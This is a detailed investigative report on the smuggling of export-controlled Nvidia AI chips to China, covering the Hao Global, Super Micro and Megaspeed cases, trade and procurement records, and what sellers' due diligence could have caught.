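|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | A company dormant since 2014 orders thousands of AI chips | Lenovo, from company records and accounts |
| Hao Global | The business addresses are vacant office suites | Lenovo, by visiting |
| Hao Global | A Thai company is said to need 2,400 chips | Lenovo, by asking the company where it would run them |
| New York warehouses (alleged) | The exporter's address is a co-working space and the classification field is blank | The shipping company that filed the export papers |
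| Janford Realtor (alleged) | An estate agency buys AI chips | Its supplier |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | The company was founded just after the controls began | Its suppliers |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | The recipients are freight companies, and somebody else pays | The carrier for the recipients, ALX's bank for the payments |

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who lied about its identity and gave false compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Hsu's lies explain why Lenovo did not know where the chips were going, but they don't fully explain why it accepted such large orders from what the US attorney, quoted by KEDT (2025), called "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". The Thai story could also have been checked. The 2,400 chips would draw roughly 3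 megawatts before cooling, so the supposed end user should have been able to name a data centre with that much spare power.

Prosecutors in the Janford case say the supplier was part of the conspiracy. If they are right, better checks by the supplier would not have helped.

### Shipments in trade records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for diversion by combining Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

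Other researchers have found even smaller consignments. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in all. The group traced one route through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China.

A customs record typically gives the declared goods, their value, and the names of the sender and recipient. An analyst can see from these records that a company imported servers and later exported similar ones. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be doing this with servers from Taiwan. The records are good evidence that somebody declared a restricted chip in a shipment sent towards China, but they can't confirm what was in the crate or who used the contents after the named recipient took delivery.

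The method also works only when the shipper names the chip. A search for Nvidia products would have missed the New York shipments, which the paperwork listed as adapters. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The Hao Global case supports that, since investigators estimate that Hsu's scheme alone got almost four times as much hardware to China as all 50 shipments combined.

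### Chinese tenders and contracts

Chinese public institutions often publish what they want to buy, sometimes down to the model of the chip. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, in which universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). That is about $30,000 per chip, a third more than Hsu had agreed to pay Lenovo, but the two figures cover different mixes of models, so the gap does not measure the smugglers' margin.

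C4ADS found that buyers often placed the chips inside much larger orders and that regional resellers with no established Nvidia licence handled many of the sales. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The other examples C4ADS published are less clear. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. A Peking University medical centre bought controlled networking equipment along with a Huawei server, but the entry lists no AI chip.

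Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined a much larger set of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. The records involved 374 companies, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and commercial intermediaries. Some of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on the Chinese military's procurement channels. Costello concluded that the controls had caused shortages and friction but had not cut off the military.

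Even a completed purchase does not prove that anyone smuggled the chip, because dealers may be selling stock imported before the restrictions. Chinese companies could lawfully import A100s until the autumn of 2022 and A800s until November 2023. When Reuters found tenders for restricted chips in 2024, it could not determine whether the eleven sellers had used stock from before the rules tightened. Nvidia said that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and that the tenders did not show any of its partners had broken the rules.

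That explanation does not work for the H200. Nvidia began shipping it only after the 2023 rule took effect, so Chinese dealers had no lawfully imported stock in August 2025. That month, according to Reuters, a medical university of the Chinese air force issued a tender for eight H200s to train a language model, though it may not have found a seller. Since January 2026, buyers may have obtained H200s under a US licence.

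### Brokers, prices and rented servers

The American cases suggest that smugglers often find a customer before they buy anything. Hsu received leads from companies in China looking for chips, and he received Fortune Global's money before he paid his deposit. The Janford defendants allegedly worked the same way. A middleman who buys to order needs little capital and never has to hold a stock of illegal goods. Grunewald thinks many smugglers are ordinary traders who discover that chips are more profitable than their usual business.

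Order sizes vary widely, from the two, four or eight chips sought by institutions in the tenders to the 2,400 ordered by Fortune Global. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months. Servers with eight B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H200, were selling for about 50% more than in the United States. If those figures are right, Chinese dealers sold about twenty times as much in one quarter as Hao Global managed to ship in total.

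Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that building data centres from smuggled parts is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agreed that schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading AI developers use, but noted that research institutes and military users generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military needs its products and says China has more than enough chips of its own. The procurement records that Costello collected seem to conflict with this, since they show military buyers asking for Nvidia chips by name.

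A user who does not want to buy or maintain a smuggled server can rent one from a company in China. Reuters found a tender from the cyberspace security school at Beihang University, which is under US sanctions, seeking a supplier to rent it H200-level computing power. Unlike a server rented in Malaysia, a server rented in China has to enter the country first, although the customer may have had no part in bringing it in.

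In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on Chinese financing filings, that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi AI models, was renting banned servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the report. Such filings can be better evidence than a tender because someone has lent money against the equipment they describe. But a lender may record equipment before anyone installs it, and a filing that names a customer doesn't establish which machines that customer used or when they entered China.

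## The Super Micro server case

Alan Hao Hsu obtained his chips by lying to a large computer maker. Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, was allegedly deceived by insiders. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that one of its founders and a manager in its Taiwan office arranged for servers to reach Chinese customers and deceived their colleagues about it.

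The original indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, named three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice-president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Liaw denies the charges. Apart from Sun's guilt, prosecutors have yet to prove any of their account in court.

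### From the purchase order to China

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the two men directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for the company's own use. Press reports have identified Company-1 as OBON, of Bangkok, but no court has tested that identification, and the case has no corporate defendants.

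Super Micro never had a licence to supply customers in China, so each order was legal only if Company-1 was really the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to make it look like the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they left for China. Throughout, the defendants allegedly messaged the brokers and Company-1 on encrypted apps about how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to keep Super Micro's compliance staff from finding out.

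### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Company-1, the intermediary, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have given a figure for the servers diverted only for the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China illegally.

The smaller figure is about a fifth of the larger one, but it covers only servers assembled in the United States and less than a month of a much longer scheme. The total that reached China could be far higher. In their March announcement, prosecutors wrote of "massive quantities" but did not give a share or claim that most of the servers were diverted, though that may well be true.

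News reports tend to use the larger figure. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. That may fairly describe what the defendants allegedly planned, but it is not the amount delivered. Even the $510 million is about ten times what investigators believe Hsu's scheme got to China.

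The AI Diffusion Rule may help explain the rush. Its worldwide licence requirement was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, so anyone using a Southeast Asian intermediary had a reason to ship before then. Prosecutors gave no motive for the timing in their announcement.

The scheme's start date is less clear. Freifeld (2026) dated it to around 2024 in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, while the later version of the Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried, gives October 2023. Both could be right if the planning started a few months before the purchases.

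### How the servers passed inspection

Super Micro's compliance staff responded to Company-1's growing orders by putting holds on shipments and beginning audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of working with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for the servers it was buying.

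Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of dummies, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines, for auditors to see at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. The real servers had already gone to China. The US Department of Justice published photographs of dummies that the group allegedly set up for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented.

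One auditor may not have seen even the dummy servers in person. Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of them to the auditor, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, according to a report carried by the Californian broadcaster KION.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own check of Company-1's purchases, and the group allegedly reused some of the dummies. Before the visit, Sun and another broker took the dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of making false statements to the Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

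According to prosecutors, the stickers were on the boxes and the dummies, and the deception targeted Super Micro's auditors and the Commerce Department. Some retellings get this wrong, including Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, which reports that the stickers were removed from shipping documents and that the decoys fooled customs inspectors. The difference matters when designing inspections, because customs officers check goods at a border, whereas the auditors and Commerce officials had come to confirm that a customer still had what it had bought.

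An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can't tell a good replica from a working server. Opening a random sample of boxes and switching on the machines would probably have exposed the dummies. But a warehouse may not have enough power to run many servers, and a customer can object that unpacking them will void a warranty or delay installation.

The boxes should have raised questions anyway. AI servers lose value quickly as faster chips come out, and a company that intends to use them wants them running. Suppose $510 million of servers had really sat in a warehouse from mid-May to December 2025. If they lose their value evenly over four years, seven months of storage would have cost the owner:

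$510 million × 7/48 ≈ $74 million

A real cloud provider might accept some of that loss if its data centre opened late, but it should then have been able to show the auditors a building site and an electricity contract.

### Where 80,000 chips could have run

Even without opening a box, a seller could have compared Company-1's orders with the electricity available to run them. Prosecutors did not give a number of chips in their announcement, but the sales figure allows a rough estimate. At $250,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server and some cooling. The total is:

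80,000 × 1.4 kW = 112,000 kW = 112 MW

Thailand's data centres had a few hundred megawatts of capacity in total. If the total was 300 megawatts and Company-1 was a Thai company planning to run the servers there, it would have needed more than a third of the country's capacity. Other companies were already using much of the country's capacity.

The result does not depend much on the type of chip. The indictment also covers servers with B200s, which cost more and use more power. At an assumed $450,000 and 14 kilowatts per server, the same money would buy about 5,600 servers. They would draw 78 megawatts, or around 100 megawatts if cooling and electrical losses add 30 per cent.

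Super Micro received the orders over two years, so its staff would not have seen the total at the start. But the $510 million of servers from spring 2025 would have been enough to raise the issue. On the first set of assumptions, they contained about 16,000 chips and needed 23 megawatts, more than twice the threshold at which BIS began recommending extra scrutiny that May. Super Micro had also sold all $2.5 billion of these servers itself, so it could calculate the total from its own invoices, whereas each supplier in the invented Malaysian order saw only a fifth of that order.

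Company-1 might have had an innocent explanation, such as renting space in Malaysia or waiting for a new data centre to open. A seller would then need to get the operator's name and the date when power would be available, and confirm both with the operator. Someone at Super Micro apparently wanted evidence of capacity, and the false leases would have looked convincing to anyone who didn't contact the landlord. BIS made missing data-centre infrastructure a red flag only on 13 May 2025, when much of the $510 million had probably already shipped.

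Company-1's funding warranted a similar check. A company that spends $2.5 billion in two years needs large revenues, wealthy owners or lenders. If Company-1 had none of these, the money most likely came from whoever was going to receive the servers.

### The state of the proceedings

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one, and added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The position of the four men was then:

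| Person | First charged | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, US citizen | March 2026 | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Chang, citizen of Taiwan | March 2026 | Fugitive |
| Sun, citizen of Taiwan | March 2026 | Pleaded guilty, awaiting sentence |
| Shao, citizen of China | December 2026 | Fugitive |

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, so no jury has weighed the evidence. He admitted four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice, which was not among the charges in March. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded as part of a deal with prosecutors and that the judge will sentence him in September 2027.

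Courts often delay sentencing a defendant who will testify against others, so the date may mean that Sun will give evidence against Liaw, though that is only a guess. Sun's plea makes it harder to argue that there was no scheme, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did.

Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, according to Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026). Patel writes that the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence in a criminal investigation, which might matter to his defence. Patel's article is a secondary account with at least one error about the dummy servers, so the new date and the subpoena need to be checked against the court record. A subpoena would not mean that Super Micro was a suspect, because grand juries also demand documents from witnesses.

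The new indictment connects the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of placing server orders through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China. It also alleges that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors prove this, the case will be stronger evidence of military demand than most of the tenders researchers have collected, but Shao would first have to be caught or surrender.

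Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own case in August 2026, indicting nine people over an alleged scheme to export AI servers. Super Micro's shares fell 4.8% that afternoon, Prior (2026) reported in *Super Micro (NASDAQ*. Investors evidently saw a connection to the company, but it is not clear that the nine had anything to do with Liaw or Company-1.

### Super Micro's position

Super Micro is not a defendant and maintains that the men deceived it too. In a letter to stakeholders in March 2026, its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the alleged conduct broke company policy and got around its controls. The company cut ties with all three men, and Liaw resigned from the board. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, which leaves out Liaw, who had been one of its most senior people until a few months earlier.

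Super Micro can only partly be seen as a victim. Its compliance staff were deceived, if the indictment is accurate, but the company also made $2.5 billion in sales, and prosecutors say the defendants acted to "drive sales and generate revenues". BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, so the company may face a civil penalty even if prosecutors never charge it.

Super Micro promoted Deanna Luna to acting chief compliance officer. In April its independent directors began an investigation, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. The investigation covers the conduct in the indictment and the company's whole trade compliance programme, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Its value will depend on whether it establishes who released the holds on Company-1's shipments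 and why nobody stopped them.

Super Micro also appointed a new finance chief, Mark Long, in October 2026. The appointment is weak evidence of a response to the smuggling case, because the company had promised in December 2024, long before the indictment, to replace his predecessor (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). The company had previously been in trouble over export controls in connection with Iran, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*.

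After the December indictment, Super Micro repeated that it no longer had any connection with the three men charged in March. It added that it had already barred dealings with Megaspeed, according to *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026) in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. If the ban was in force when Shao allegedly placed his orders, his companies would have helped Megaspeed get around Super Micro's rules as well as US rules.

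### When the seller's own staff take part

BIS wrote its May 2025 guidance for sellers who want to know where their servers are going, and the guidance relies on the seller's staff to judge customers' answers. If the manager responsible for the sale helps a customer prepare those answers, that customer's file will look better than an honest customer's, because the manager knows what the compliance department wants to see.

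Super Micro's compliance team noticed the growing orders and put holds on them, which is roughly what BIS would have wanted. But the team seems to have lacked the authority to keep the holds in place when a founder and board member wanted the servers to ship. More red flags would not have solved this problem.

A company can make that kind of interference harder by requiring someone outside the sales department to approve the release of any hold and report it to independent directors. It can also choose and pay for the auditor itself, and have the auditor contact the data centre without going through the account manager. A determined founder might still get around these rules, but would need more people to help and would leave more records.

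Companies outside the seller, such as Nvidia and the customer's bank, can also check. Government inspectors do not depend on the sales department, although the December 2025 visit suggests they can be shown the same dummy servers as other inspectors. The think tank FDD (2026) called the March indictment a major success for federal law enforcement. The arrests were a success, but prosecutors charged the men about ten months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China.

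Another case shows that a seller's staff can question a customer even when the company has a lot of money to lose. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national and two US citizens over a large server order that was supposedly for a company in Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice, a defendant named English asked the seller in January 2024 to include two other men in an email discussion of a coming compliance review. The seller replied that one of the men had a company in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. It also reminded English that US companies could not freely sell to businesses with headquarters in China. English had paid the seller more than $20 million that month. In February, the company that made the chips for 600 of the servers began trying to verify the end user.

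## Megaspeed, a cloud company under suspicion

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China. In December 2026, prosecutors in the Super Micro case accused a Chinese businessman of hiding that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and by early December prosecutors had announced no charges against the company.

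For a company founded in 2023, it bought on an enormous scale. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Bloomberg's finding that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. The total comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, and more than half of it was from Nvidia's Blackwell line, which includes the B200. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used above for the Super Micro servers, Megaspeed would need:

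136,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 190 MW

That is nineteen times the data-centre capacity at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny, although Megaspeed spread its chips over several sites. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed operates in countries including Indonesia and Malaysia, and that its main customers include the Chinese internet group Alibaba. Renting chips to Alibaba outside China was generally lawful at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

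### Who owns Megaspeed

Because of that proviso, who owns Megaspeed matters as much as whether chips were smuggled. If its ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed a licence for every advanced chip they supplied to it from November 2023 onward.

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese company called 7Road. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation from October 2025, describes 7Road as a gaming company with state-backed investors. In a letter that month asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Tom Cotton called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, but he was relying on the same Times article (Cotton, 2025). When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List a year later, it listed "7Road International" as an alias of the Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed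 and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The shared name suggests that Megaspeed and 7Road had not fully separated, but it does not establish who owns the shares.

Megaspeed's management also seems to have been largely in China. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found only two employees in the Singapore office and reported that most of the directors were based in China. Cotton's letter describes the chief executive at the time, James Tan, as a Singaporean living in Shanghai. BIS could argue that a company run from Shanghai has its headquarters there, even if it is registered in Singapore. Nvidia defended Megaspeed after the Times article appeared and denied that the company had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

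The Financial Times reported that Alibaba had lent money to Megaspeed and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. The loan alone would not trigger the ultimate-parent rule, because it does not make Alibaba the owner. But if Megaspeed defaulted, Alibaba could take over a business that presumably holds thousands of servers, which Alibaba could not have bought without a licence. Grunewald thinks the arrangement looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. An ordinary loan to a fast-growing supplier might look similar to outsiders, so the terms would matter, particularly whether Alibaba could decide who else used the servers.

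Megaspeed quickly bought about $2 billion of chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington had sanctioned for helping the Chinese military. The subsidiary could still trade because the Entity List did not automatically cover affiliates. Nvidia did not sell directly to Megaspeed on those orders, but it knew the company well enough to make it an official Cloud Partner, which Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. He is puzzled that such a new company obtained this status so quickly. Partner status may be weak evidence of good conduct. Singapore has accused the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first Cloud Partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation, which he denies.

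### Nvidia's search for the chips

Cotton's letter mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia did its own audit later that year at the US government's request.

Nvidia found about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000, more than a third of the customs total, unaccounted for. Megaspeed would have paid around $1.7 billion for those 50,000 at the average price, and they would fill 6,250 servers with eight chips each. Any error in the customs data would affect the size of the shortfall. Customs officers might, for instance, have recorded some servers twice as they moved between Indonesia and Malaysia, but it would take a great many such errors to explain 50,000 chips.

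Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and announced that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. In early November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and no relation to Alice Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Grunewald points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how many it found in the warehouses. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of the eight said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

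Each of these findings has an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one:

| Finding | If Megaspeed diverted chips | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 chips missing in the first audit | They had gone to China | They were in warehouses that Nvidia had not yet visited |
| Two operators say they have no Megaspeed servers | Nvidia's staff saw someone else's machines, or none | The operators know their tenant by another name, or the servers had moved |
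| Nvidia later identifies nearly all the chips | Megaspeed showed it replicas or the same servers twice | The chips were waiting for data-centre space |

The second innocent explanation is plausible because Megaspeed's group includes companies with different names, such as Speedmatrix in Malaysia. An operator that signed a contract with Speedmatrix might truthfully deny having a customer called Megaspeed. Nvidia could clear this up by naming the tenant at each of the two sites.

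The third is harder to judge. A company that buys this fast may well receive servers before it has power for them. But Megaspeed earned nothing from chips it was not renting out, and at the four-year life assumed earlier for the Super Micro servers, 50,000 idle chips would lose about $35 million in value a month.

The reliability of the second count depends on how Nvidia carried it out. Nvidia sold the chips, so it can compare their serial numbers with its own records, which rules out most honest mistakes. But if its staff only read labels on boxes, they could have been fooled the way prosecutors say Super Micro's auditors were. Reading the serial numbers electronically from running machines would have been much safer.

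Nvidia also counted the chips over many months. Unless it recorded every serial number, Megaspeed could have moved servers between sites and had them counted twice. If Nvidia did record them all, the count would be strong evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because nobody could easily recover 50,000 chips from scattered buyers in China. Even then, Megaspeed could ship servers out after the auditors left. Nvidia hopes to reduce that risk with tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Customers the auditors never identify may also be using chips that are in the right building.

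Other allegations rest on anonymous sources. People familiar with a related Chinese company told The Information, a technology news site, that Megaspeed either rented out its chips from Southeast Asia or shipped them into China. Two people who know Alice Huang told the site that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is far more than Megaspeed's known imports, so if the figure is right, many of the chips came from elsewhere. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling any chips.

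### The US inquiry and Nvidia's lawyer

The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, the month of the inspection in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in what became a criminal investigation.

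Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave House committees a somewhat different chronology on 2 December 2026. He testified that US authorities had already sought Megaspeed records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). A careful seller would want to know what prompted such a request, though it does not prove the customer guilty. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis of the 183-page transcript, reports that Teter also said he ordered the block on Megaspeed in October 2025, four months later than the official date.

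If the June date is right, Nvidia acted within weeks of the government's broad request, but in October it was publicly defending a customer it had already cut off. If Teter's date is right, Nvidia left the account open for months after BIS agents inspected the customer, and closed it the month the New York Times article appeared. The delay may not have put many more chips at risk. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down on smuggling that summer.

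In August 2025 Teter contacted Commerce officials working on the case and mentioned Jeff Kessler, a senior official at the department, according to American press reports summarised by 吳 (2026) in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*. Those reports link the contact to a halt in the Commerce inquiry. Department officials say Kessler never told investigators to share information with Nvidia or to interfere, according to 黃 (2026) in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department.

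These accounts can be reconciled. The joint statement places the handover after the June inspection but does not date it or mention Teter, so he may have contacted the investigators before the Justice Department took over without causing the change. His reason for contacting them is more relevant to due diligence. The Republican chairmen of the two House committees say that Nvidia approached the US government after Alice Huang had asked for information about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed (the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026)). A supplier that learns its customer is under investigation has good reason to question it, but if the chairmen are right, Nvidia was also passing the customer's questions on to the government.

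Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had favoured restricting Megaspeed for months, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than finding that they had diverted anything. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary. If other evidence confirms this, the listing covers part of Alibaba's own group as well as one of its suppliers.

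Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company has also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

### The chief executive's conflict of interest

In November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but the Justice Department has not concluded that she was an intelligence officer, and China calls the claim groundless. Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, after President Trump intervened, and BIS announced the Entity List decision a few hours later (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026)).

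Huang testified that he had been in "sporadic" contact with her from late 2023 until a few months before the interview, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. That covers most of the period when Megaspeed was buying chips. Employees may hesitate to question a customer if their chief executive is close to the person who runs it, even if he never mentions the account to them. The usual remedy is for the executive to disclose the relationship and leave decisions about the customer to someone else.

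Huang's defence is partly that compliance was not his job. He told the House committees that Teter was responsible for checking customers, and that he could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. By the end of their interviews, both men were describing compliance as a shared responsibility, according to Sharpe Research. Teter says he told Huang about the block "right away", whereas Huang told senators that he had only just learned why Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. These accounts could both be true, since Huang could have heard about the block without hearing the reasons for it. But it would be odd for a chief executive not to ask why his company had dropped a customer of this size, especially one he knew personally.

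### Huang's statements in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could hide it in a backpack, and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them. He said the supply chain was "complicated and vast" and had "sources of leakages". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) sets the two statements side by side.

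Huang's earlier statement was weak even when he made it. Freight companies move two-tonne machines every day, and the smugglers in the Hao Global case had shipped circuit boards, which are much lighter. BIS had just published its red flags, and that same month it asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. Huang may not have known about the request, and none of this proved that a particular chip had reached China, but there was already evidence for him to look at.

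Huang also changed his account of Megaspeed within two days. On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he wrote only that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips". Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observes that the second version could still be true if investigators find that Megaspeed did divert chips. Hanson also noticed that Huang had dropped a written assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. At the hearing, however, Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

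Huang's main assurance in the Senate statement is that, as far as he believes, Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This does not fully address the legal test of "knowledge", which a seller cannot escape by avoiding the facts. Nvidia could be liable even if it sincerely trusted Megaspeed, if it maintained that trust by not looking into warning signs.

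### How much a chip designer has to know

Nvidia's critics think it avoided looking for problems. The chairmen of the two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, told him he had put profits ahead of security for years (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). These are politicians' opinions, and neither committee has published a finding that Nvidia broke the law.

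Caro argues more broadly that Nvidia's business grew without the company ever needing to know where its products went. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it booked $23.7 billion, 18 per cent of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent of revenue. At least $21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore must have gone somewhere else. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is legal and common, so the gap does not measure smuggling. But nobody reading Nvidia's published accounts could tell which country the chips were in.

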